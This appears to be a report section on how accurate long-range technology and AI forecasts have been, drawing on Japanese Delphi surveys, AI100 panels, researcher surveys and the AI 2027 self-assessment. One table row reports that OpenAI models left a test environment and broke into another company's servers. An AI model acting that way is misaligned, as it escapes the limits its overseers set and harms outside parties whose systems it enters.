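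Scenarios also go out of date. The Government Office for Science dated its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) January 2024, published them in April 2025, and replaced them 14 months later. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI also moved too fast for the yearly schedule of the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence, and the January 2025 edition needed two updates before the next edition appeared in February 2026. Officials who commit to one set of scenarios may soon be preparing for the wrong futures.

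A second objection is that officials can justify any decision if the range of futures is wide enough. They can cite Slow Burn if they want to wait, or Take-Off if they want a large budget. Sarma and colleagues note the second problem, that planners could use the risk of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending.

Leaving out probabilities makes this worse. Officials can adopt policies that are worth having in every scenario without asking which future is likely, but many choices involve a trade-off. If only Slow Burn and Augmented Growth were possible, the revised training scheme would be cheaper on average only if the chance of Slow Burn was above about 13 per cent. At that chance, the saving in Slow Burn and the extra cost in Augmented Growth, each weighted by its probability, are both about £17 million. To make that choice, a department needs at least a rough idea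 of the odds as well as the scenarios, like the tax office choosing between two AI systems.

Triggers can also fail because people may measure them differently or not at all. For example, RAND's threshold of automating half of AI research could be measured in tasks or working hours. Suppose a laboratory has 60 one-hour tasks and 40 ten-hour tasks, and AI systems do all the one-hour tasks. That automates 60 per cent of the tasks but only 13 per cent of the working hours (60 out of 460). The laboratory could honestly report either figure, but only the first would activate the trigger. AI companies also hold most of the data and may be reluctant to share it.

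Even a clear measurement achieves nothing if no one has to act on it, and companies do not have to keep their own promises to pause development. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, only 5 per cent of the experts expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

If they are right, a government will probably make its most important decisions about AI in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. Scenario planning could still help then, provided officials had already drafted the emergency powers, decided who would use them and rehearsed the first few weeks.

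## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Most foresight exercises included no check of their results, but researchers have since scored several thousand old forecasts. The main success rates they report range from 10 to 89 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in the scoring rules, so the rates mean little unless the reader knows who judged the forecasts and what they counted as a success.

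### Japan's surveys of 1971 to 1992

Japan has the longest record, because it has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971 and has later asked experts to assess the old topics. Yokoo describes an assessment from the end of 2009 that covered the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics and each looked about thirty years ahead. Twelve panels of experts judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had been fully or partially realised.

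The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A technology predicted for 1985 that appeared in 2008 counted as a success. The 70 per cent therefore measures how often the experts named something that eventually happened, not how accurately they predicted its date.

"Partially realised" was also a generous category. A topic qualified if part of it had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. In 1992 experts predicted that by 2016 humanity would help to balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy, producing less waste heat and trapping less heat in the atmosphere. In 2009 the assessors judged this partially realised.

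The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* separates full from partial success. The institute, a Japanese research body, compared how each survey's topics stood about twenty years on:

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
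| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If each survey is weighted by its number of topics, about 18 per cent of the topics had come about fully after twenty years and another 53 per cent partly.

The fall from 28 to 10 per cent may reflect a change in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. The institute points out that topics about when scientists would understand something or when a technology would be in widespread use grew from 20 per cent of the first survey to 33 per cent of the fifth. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often chose "partly realised".

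The institute's figures suggest another cause. Experts expected 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey to be realised soon, but only 2 per cent of those in the fifth. Yokoo found that such topics generally had higher realisation rates, so a survey with few of them would score worse even if its experts were just as good. The assessments also took place twenty years apart, and the assessors may have become stricter.

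The share of topics that had been fully realised grew as the years passed, but the share not realised at all barely fell from about 30 per cent. Yokoo concludes that the unrealised topics were either impossible to achieve within a few decades or no longer mattered.

The institute later assessed 1,596 topics for NISTEP, as described in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). Most came from the sixth and seventh surveys, and 147 came from the fifth, where earlier assessors had judged them unrealised. The researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports. They sent the topics they could not settle to experts in an online questionnaire, then held panels and interviews with people experienced in foresight work. Again, about 70 per cent of the topics had been fully or partly realised.

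This assessment is more trustworthy than panel opinion alone because the assessors searched for evidence. But they could mark a topic as partly realised if its definition was unclear and something like it had happened to some extent. This made vague topics easier to count as successes than precise ones. The success rate was about 70 per cent in both assessments, but both were lenient about partial success, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a stricter judge would have scored the surveys.

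### Three ways the Japanese panels went wrong

Sometimes the experts were much too cautious. In the sixth survey, they predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. The 1971 panel had about 25 fewer years of research to draw on, but its forecast of a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000 was much closer.

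Yokoo blames the use of medians for hiding a better-informed minority, but one cannot tell from a median whether such a minority existed. Experts may also be too quick to assume that progress in biology takes a long time. In the 1992 survey, they expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were realised earlier than predicted. Across all fields, between 20 and 30 per cent of the topics that experts had placed after the assessment date had already been at least partly realised.

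Preventing the spread of cancer shows the opposite error. The experts moved the date back every time NISTEP or its predecessors asked them:

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

The last three surveys give two dates because the organisers listed the topic under both medicine and life science. The answers to practically the same question differed by three or four years. In the ninth survey, experts expected a preventive drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

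A health ministry that read only the 1987 survey would have seen that experts expected a treatment in fifteen to eighteen years. Earlier editions would have shown that experts had always expected it in about that time, which suggests that they did not know when it would come. Officials can easily make the same comparison for any foresight exercise that repeats its questions.

The third kind of error was to expect the right service from the wrong technology. In 1992, experts predicted that by 2004 Japan would have automatic connections to ISDN networks in almost every country. ISDN was a way of carrying voice and data over digital telephone lines. The worldwide network never came about because, according to the assessors, an alternative technology arrived.

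Yet in 1982 another panel had predicted an international data network covering almost every country by 1994, and Yokoo lists that topic among the successes. Neither panel used the word "internet". The earlier topic described what people would be able to do, so it could still come true when the technology changed, while the later one named a particular system. A government preparing its laws for worldwide data traffic could have relied on either forecast, but a telephone company deciding whether to buy ISDN equipment would have needed to know which system would be adopted.

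Forecasts for solar cells had a similar history. In 1987, experts expected large panels of amorphous silicon, a cheap form of the material, to turn more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004, and assessors later judged the topic unrealised. For the ninth survey, the organisers kept the 20 per cent target but no longer specified the material, which made the topic more robust but also easier to satisfy.

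### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains how Albright scored the 100 forecasts. Eight experts with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 5 a prediction that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower,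 and about 45 of the 100 met this standard.

The judges were most impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. They disagreed most over vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with no more than about half in any other field.

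Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, and Muehlhauser concludes that they probably meant this literally. A score of 45 per cent is low for forecasts made with such confidence, though it might be respectable for 33-year forecasts presented as even bets. They put 25 further innovations on a separate, "less likely" list, on which they would have accepted bets at odds between 5 to 1 for and 5 to 1 against. The top of that range implies a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first hundred more likely still.

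Such confidence leads to a poor Brier score. If Kahn and Wiener had given every innovation a 90 per cent chance, and 45 of the 100 had come about, their score would have been 0.45 (0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9²), far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent to everything. A reader in 1967 could have learned a good deal from the list about which innovations to watch, but would have greatly overestimated how many would come about.

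### Military forecasts for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published or written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a US Army study, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out statements too vague to assess, such as one about the growing role of information.

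Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements. Each assessed only the subjects they knew, so between four and ten people judged each statement. A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or begun to use one, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than a simple average, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to clear published evidence.

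The average score was 0.76. Counting every forecast that scored at least 0.5 as correct gives a success rate of 81 per cent. Kott and Perconti also report that 89 per cent of forecasts pointed to areas where researchers had made significant advances and were still actively investing. This last measure is too lenient to be much use for judging accuracy. A forecast of a weapon could pass even if engineers had worked on it for thirty years without finishing it, and armed forces partly choose which research stays active.

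Before the forecasts were scored, Kott and Perconti removed the original caveats. They changed statements that a technology might be available by 2020, if research went well, to say that it would be. This made the forecasts easier to score, but it was unfair to cautious writers and hid whether their doubts were justified. Kott and Perconti recognised this and declined to rank the forecasters.

The results varied widely by category:

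| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The three categories about information had an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the four about physical effects. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. If a score of 0.5 or higher counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. If only scores above 0.5 count, the figures are 32 and 27.

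The lowest score needs careful interpretation because its category contained contradictory forecasts, so accurate assessors could not have given it full marks. One source predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicles would have laser weapons. Forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way.

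Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, conclude that long-range technology forecasts are accurate enough to guide long-term research spending. Their employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The detailed scores are still useful, particularly the contrast between the two categories, because a general bias in favor of forecasting would have raised the scores in both.

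They compare their result with an even smaller study of forecasts from 1981 about mental health care. The forecasters had predicted that nine developments would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right. This was a fairer test than most, because a forecaster could not succeed by expecting everything to happen. But with only 18 questions, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

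### Scoring the year as well as the event

None of these assessments penalised a forecast whose predicted year was much too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule, under which the predicted year could be wrong by at most 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

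According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that about 38 per cent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14 per cent at longer ones. The study excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14 per cent figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of thirty-year reports. Fye and colleagues also found that expert judgement was best at identifying which events would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

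*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to new forecasts and did not find the same decline. Mullins had worked on the earlier study, and Muehlhauser commissioned this one for Open Philanthropy. Researchers extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including United Nations population studies, NASA reports and RAND's 1964 Delphi study, and could check 435 of them. The success rate was 34 per cent at a horizon of ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that.

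The success rate is similar for short and long forecasts partly because the scoring rule allows much larger errors in long ones. With a 30 per cent tolerance, a ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years, and a thirty-year forecast has a window of nineteen.

Mullins compared the results with random guessing, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. On average, a guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the rate would be about 12 per cent at ten years (7 ÷ 59) and 32 per cent at thirty (19 ÷ 59). Ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses, while forecasts looking about thirty years ahead barely did better than guesses. This calculation is rough, because real events are not spread evenly over time, but it suggests that the equal success rates do not reflect equal skill.

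Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but the test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method that passed might have been better, equal or slightly worse. Once outliers were removed, expert panels succeeded 17 per cent of the time, below the 21 per cent for guessing, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

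Among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, forecasts based on quantitative trends were the most accurate, at 48 per cent. This supports the earlier finding that trends are more useful than expert opinion for predicting dates. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, while the trend forecasts came mainly from the United Nations and NASA. The comparison is therefore partly between a panel imagining new inventions and demographers extending population curves, and a fair test would apply both methods to the same questions.

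According to Mullins, forecasters were about equally likely to predict an event too early or too late. This finding covers only events that happened, so it leaves out the most optimistic forecasts, which predicted events that never came about. In the RAND study, the events that researchers could date arrived on average six years sooner than the panels expected, but about two-thirds of the predicted events had no arrival date. The panels were too cautious about some inventions and far too hopeful about others.

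### Why 14 per cent and 70 per cent can both be correct

The main studies used very different tests:

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo, Japan's first five surveys | 4,320 | Up to about 30 years | Full or partial realisation in any year before the assessment | About 70% |
| Institute for Future Engineering, the same surveys | About 4,300 | Up to about 30 years | Full realisation about 20 years on | 10–28% |
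| Institute for Future Engineering, fifth to seventh surveys | 1,596 | Up to about 30 years | Full or partial realisation by the assessment | About 70% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "good" or better for an innovation that arrived by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10 years; 11 to 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | About 38%; 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
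| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |

A hypothetical example shows how much the measured accuracy of forecasts depends on what counts as success. Suppose experts in 2000 predict that 50 technologies will arrive in 2020, and evaluators check the predictions in 2030. They find that seven technologies arrived in full between 2014 and 2026, within six years of the predicted date (30 per cent of the twenty-year horizon). Eight arrived in full outside those years, 20 arrived partly, and 15 did not arrive at all.

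| Scoring rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial realisation in any year | 35 | 70% |
| The same, but partial realisation counts as half | 25 | 50% |
| Full realisation in any year | 15 | 30% |
| Full realisation within 30% of the horizon | 7 | 14% |

The experts have the same skill in every row. A science ministry choosing subjects for basic research might reasonably use the first rule, because it wants to know which ideas will produce results. A ministry deciding when to close a training college needs a rule closer to the last one.

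Real forecasts show the same effect on a smaller scale. Of the 423 forecasts left in Mullins's data after removing outliers, 236 concerned events that researchers could date, and 152 of those events fell within the allowed window. The success rate is 56 per cent if every datable event counts, but 36 per cent if only those within the window do.

Differences in scoring rules don't fully explain the gaps between studies. Mullins and Fye and colleagues used the same test, but for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, Mullins found a success rate of 33 per cent and Fye and colleagues found 14 per cent. Open Philanthropy chose documents for their analytical rigour, and many of the forecasts in them were about population, which changes slowly, but the technology forecasts alone still succeeded 37 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent rate therefore seems specific to one collection of forecasts, and sceptics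 should not quote it as the normal rate for long-range work.

All of these scores also leave out important technologies that nobody forecast. Suppose a panel lists 100 technologies and 70 of them come about, but 140 important technologies arrive over the same period. The realisation rate is 70 per cent, yet the panel forecast only half of the important technologies that arrived. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected. However, neither they nor the other studies counted the omissions. Evaluators could count them by asking a new panel to list the most important technologies of the past twenty years before looking at the old forecasts.

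### Why information technology scores best

In several of these records, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields. Albright found this pattern in the 1967 forecasts, and Kott and Perconti found it in those from the 1990s. Yokoo reports that a high share of information technology topics were fully realised, while the shares for transport and energy were low. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain the difference from their data.

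Albright's explanation is that computing and communications followed steady trends. Forecasters in 1967 could see that the machines were becoming more capable and cheaper. As costs fell, more people could experiment with them and find new uses, which kept the trend going. Chip makers also planned around the trend, so forecasters who extended it were partly predicting what companies were already trying to do.

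Cost probably also matters. Japanese assessors often named it as the obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans. A railway or power station has to be built anew in each place that needs it, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing. Kott and Perconti's scoring rules may add to this advantage, because they counted a technology as available once a single sensor had been tested, and sensors are usually cheaper to build and test than new aircraft.

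Some of the gap may also come from how the forecasts were worded. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of Kahn and Wiener's successes, would have been hard to get wrong because it did not specify what the computers would do. A forecast of a solar cell with a named material and a required efficiency could fail even if solar power flourished. To separate the effect of subject from that of wording, researchers would have to compare equally precise forecasts, which none of these studies did.

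Some information technology forecasts also failed when they depended on more than cheaper machines. In 1977 Japanese experts expected people to be able to program computers by voice by 1996, but assessors later found too little demand for it. In 1992 Japanese experts predicted that better methods of checking programs would let engineers develop large, error-free software quickly by 2009. The assessors attributed that failure to technical difficulty. Faster chips could run the checks sooner, but engineers still needed a method for proving that a large program had no errors.

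## How accurate forecasts and roadmaps about AI have been

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Several of the field's founders expected machines as capable as people within a generation. Since about 2021, most experts have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. Economic forecasts about AI are harder to judge, because companies have spent more on AI than many people expected, while the benefits have been slow to appear in national statistics.

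### The early optimists

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), collects these and similar statements.

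Because the site collects failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often early researchers were wrong. But Simon, Newell and Moravec were leading figures, and they were all too optimistic. Simon and Newell had almost no trend to extend, only a few programs that proved simple theorems or played weak chess. Moravec did have one, the growth of computing power, and it continued much as he expected. But he could not use it to predict when anyone would know how to write a humanlike program for the faster machines.

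### Stanford's five-yearly panels

In 2014 Stanford University accepted a proposal from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft for a hundred-year study of AI, known as AI100. Every five years, a new panel of researchers answers the same standing questions, so each panel can check the one before. AI100 has produced reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

The 2016 panel played down fears of machines turning on people and warned that such fears could get in the way of making AI safe, according to GeekWire. The 2021 panel had 17 members, and AI100 presented their "insider's" perspective as one of the study's strengths. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021), published 14 months before ChatGPT came out, listed language models among the notable advances of the previous five years. But the panel did not foresee what would happen when companies made the models much larger.

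The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired its panel of twelve, which admitted that the 2021 report had not predicted ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The table compares some earlier expectations with the position in 2026. It draws on Infobae, SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford* and the list of findings in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026).

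| Subject | Earlier expectation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | The 2021 panel thought AI was unlikely to develop it | Large language models proved the prediction wrong |
| Creative work, mathematics and software | Many people thought these were beyond AI's reach | AI is already transforming all three |
| Military AI | Mostly a matter of speculation | Armed forces use it in active conflicts |
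| AI systems acting against instructions | Many people regarded it as science fiction | OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's servers |

The panel's own wording, that "few people" predicted where AI would be today, is more accurate than Wooldridge's comment to reporters that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models or how fast they would spread. His comment was slightly too strong because in January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published evidence that a language model's errors fall steadily as developers add data and computing power, and the company then spent heavily on that basis.

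Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a talk by Wooldridge about the report, asks why the field's own insiders underestimated how far this approach would go. Money is probably part of the answer. According to Infobae, developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021, while training one in 2026 costs about $500 million. Even a researcher who fully trusted the 2020 evidence would have had to guess that investors would pay a hundred times as much within five years. The evidence was also about how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so nobody could tell from it at what point better prediction would start to look like common sense.

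Insiders may also have been biased by their past work. Many had spent their careers on methods for building knowledge or reasoning into programs by hand, and scaling, the strategy of adding ever more data and computing power, made much of that work unnecessary. Such a bias is plausible but difficult to test for after the fact.

The 2026 panel thinks scaling is running short of good data and becoming too expensive. It expects progress to depend more on efficient algorithms and on models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. In March 2025, the effective altruism writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and more time to reason, and expected all of them to keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that they still are. The two views overlap on reasoning but differ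 on training. The 2031 panel should be able to settle the disagreement by looking at what the best models cost and whether the extra spending improved them.

The Stanford AI100 panel writes in the last of its report's twelve takeaways, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The warning is honest, but an official cannot tell from it which chapters will age fastest.

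### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues have asked large groups of AI researchers the same questions three times. The best-known question is when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

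| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and researchers probably changed their minds after seeing the same product as everyone else. In the Japanese forecasts about cancer, by contrast, the expected date kept moving later. A ministry that based a plan on the 2022 survey would have learned, before spending most of the money, that researchers now expected the date to come 13 years sooner.

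The wording of the question has an even larger effect. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey, it was 69 years later. Respondents may imagine different things when they read the two questions. Before the one about occupations, they are asked to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which perhaps brings to mind everything a machine would have to get right. Grace and colleagues also found that people give later dates when asked for the probability of success by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability.

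Neither date is simply correct. An official who quotes 2047 without the definition is giving the earlier of two answers from the same people, probably without knowing about the later one.

The definitions also make comparison with other surveys difficult. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In 2026, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, was 2050. But that date assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the panel gave a probability of only 80 per cent. Together, the answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50 per cent.

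Nobody will be able to score these dates for a long time, but some of the smaller questions can already be checked. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do so by about 2023, three years early. One question proves little, but the larger collections of resolved forecasts show errors in the same direction.

### Forecasts that have come due

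In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted how well AI would do on several tests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that both groups underestimated progress on three of them: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Both groups also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group put on a result at least as good as the real one.

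| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four results, although they too gave each less than an even chance. The same advances in language models produced all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing them all, which would be a disastrous record. One surprise is much weaker evidence of poor forecasting, because even a good forecaster will occasionally see something happen that she rated at 10 per cent.

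The institute's newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), may be heading for further surprises, which would be harder to excuse. The institute started it in 2025 and surveys its members repeatedly. According to LEAP, the 277 experts in one round included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers from policy institutes. The institute says the panel's median forecasts for a difficult coding test look low beside recent results. Members also disagree a great deal, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60 per cent of the test's hard problems by 2030. The institute plans to make good use of this disagreement by finding out who was most accurate on such questions and then looking at what those people believe about other subjects.

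Another LEAP question asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and a newsletter report is not enough to settle the matter. If the proof stands, any panelists who expected this to take until the 2030s were too cautious.

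Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from a survey about 2025 with the actual results. Forecasters were about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of fixing software bugs and operating a computer. Their forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, was 20 percentage points too low.

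Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and suggests two causes for the Cybench error. Some respondents relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. This second mistake was about companies' behaviour rather than about AI, and it matters for policy because officials also learn about capabilities mainly from what companies publish.

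The outcomes used to judge forecasts can also be revised. After publishing its comparison, Epoch AI raised the best 2025 score on the computer-use test from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent, which changed the forecasts' errors.

Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. He says that when they promised a development in six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. He also found that his own March 2025 figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

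His ranking is useful but needs some care. People who habitually predict fast progress, as company leaders have a financial reason to do, will look good after 18 months of fast progress and might look much worse after 18 slow months. However, their errors were small, and an official can correct for a consistent delay.

### How *AI 2027*'s authors graded it

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their scenario, *AI 2027*, with what had happened in 2025. They estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

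At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a year of change in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. On the computer-use test, for example, the scenario had AI agents scoring 65 per cent by the middle of 2025, but real ones reached that level only towards the end of the year. If everything continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer, due 23 months after publication, would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

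The qualitative predictions are easier to judge correct. *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that the best ones would cost hundreds of dollars a month. That was a fair description, but it set no threshold for "unreliable", so a lenient judge could mark it correct as easily as the Japanese assessors did with vague topics.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, deciding how to combine different measures into one percentage and which descriptions had held up. They reported that reality was behind their scenario, which makes it less likely that they were protecting its reputation. An outsider might still have weighted the measures differently, and their percentage was given only "very roughly," so it could be considerably higher or lower.

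The technologist Ramez Naam is more critical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the *AI 2027* scenario with figures that OpenAI published about research tasks inside the company. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than in the scenario or in forecasts that extend METR's measurements of task length. He thinks the benchmarks mislead because a computer has to be able to mark them, which favours tidy tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day.

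If Naam is right, the 65 per cent figure is too generous as a guide to real work, because some of the measures behind it are benchmarks of this kind. But four or five months is a short period, and most of his evidence comes from one company. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published enough. He describes many of the forecasters' predictions as "stunningly accurate", so he objects to using test results to predict how much work AI will do.

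### Spending came early and the benefits are late

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania separates two predictions that people often treat as one: that AI would improve very quickly, and that it would transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly correct, but he questions the second, asking where the economic growth and job losses are.

Forecasts of spending have, if anything, been too low. Lee (2025), in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, gave a 75 per cent chance that five large technology companies would invest more than $500 billion in 2026, and expected slower growth than in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, just four of the five planned by the spring to invest about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than the year before. Lee also gave an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue targets. Anthropic's target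 was $15 billion, and Reuters reported that by the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, enough to earn the whole target in three months.

The return on this investment is less visible. "AI is not yet paying its way," the 2026 Stanford panel writes. Constantin reports that the panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Infobae noted that another chapter of the same report treats American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of such an effect. The contradiction is understandable, since productivity figures are noisy and economists often need years to explain them, but it means a finance ministry cannot learn from the report whether the effect has begun.

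Effects on particular groups may appear sooner. Infobae describes the panel's evidence on workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI does part of the job. By June 2026, their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed work. Research by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no rise in unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. Predictions of mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong, as predictions of no change may have been.

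Economic forecasts are harder to check against outcomes than benchmark forecasts, because people who predict a transformation seldom say how large it will be or when it will come. The yearly State of AI Report, written by investors, is one of the few publications that make dated predictions about business and politics as well as technology and later grade them. Its editors count 31 clear successes among the 59 predictions in the 2018 to 2024 editions, or 53 per cent. For the 2025 edition, they count two clear successes among ten predictions, with five more partly right.

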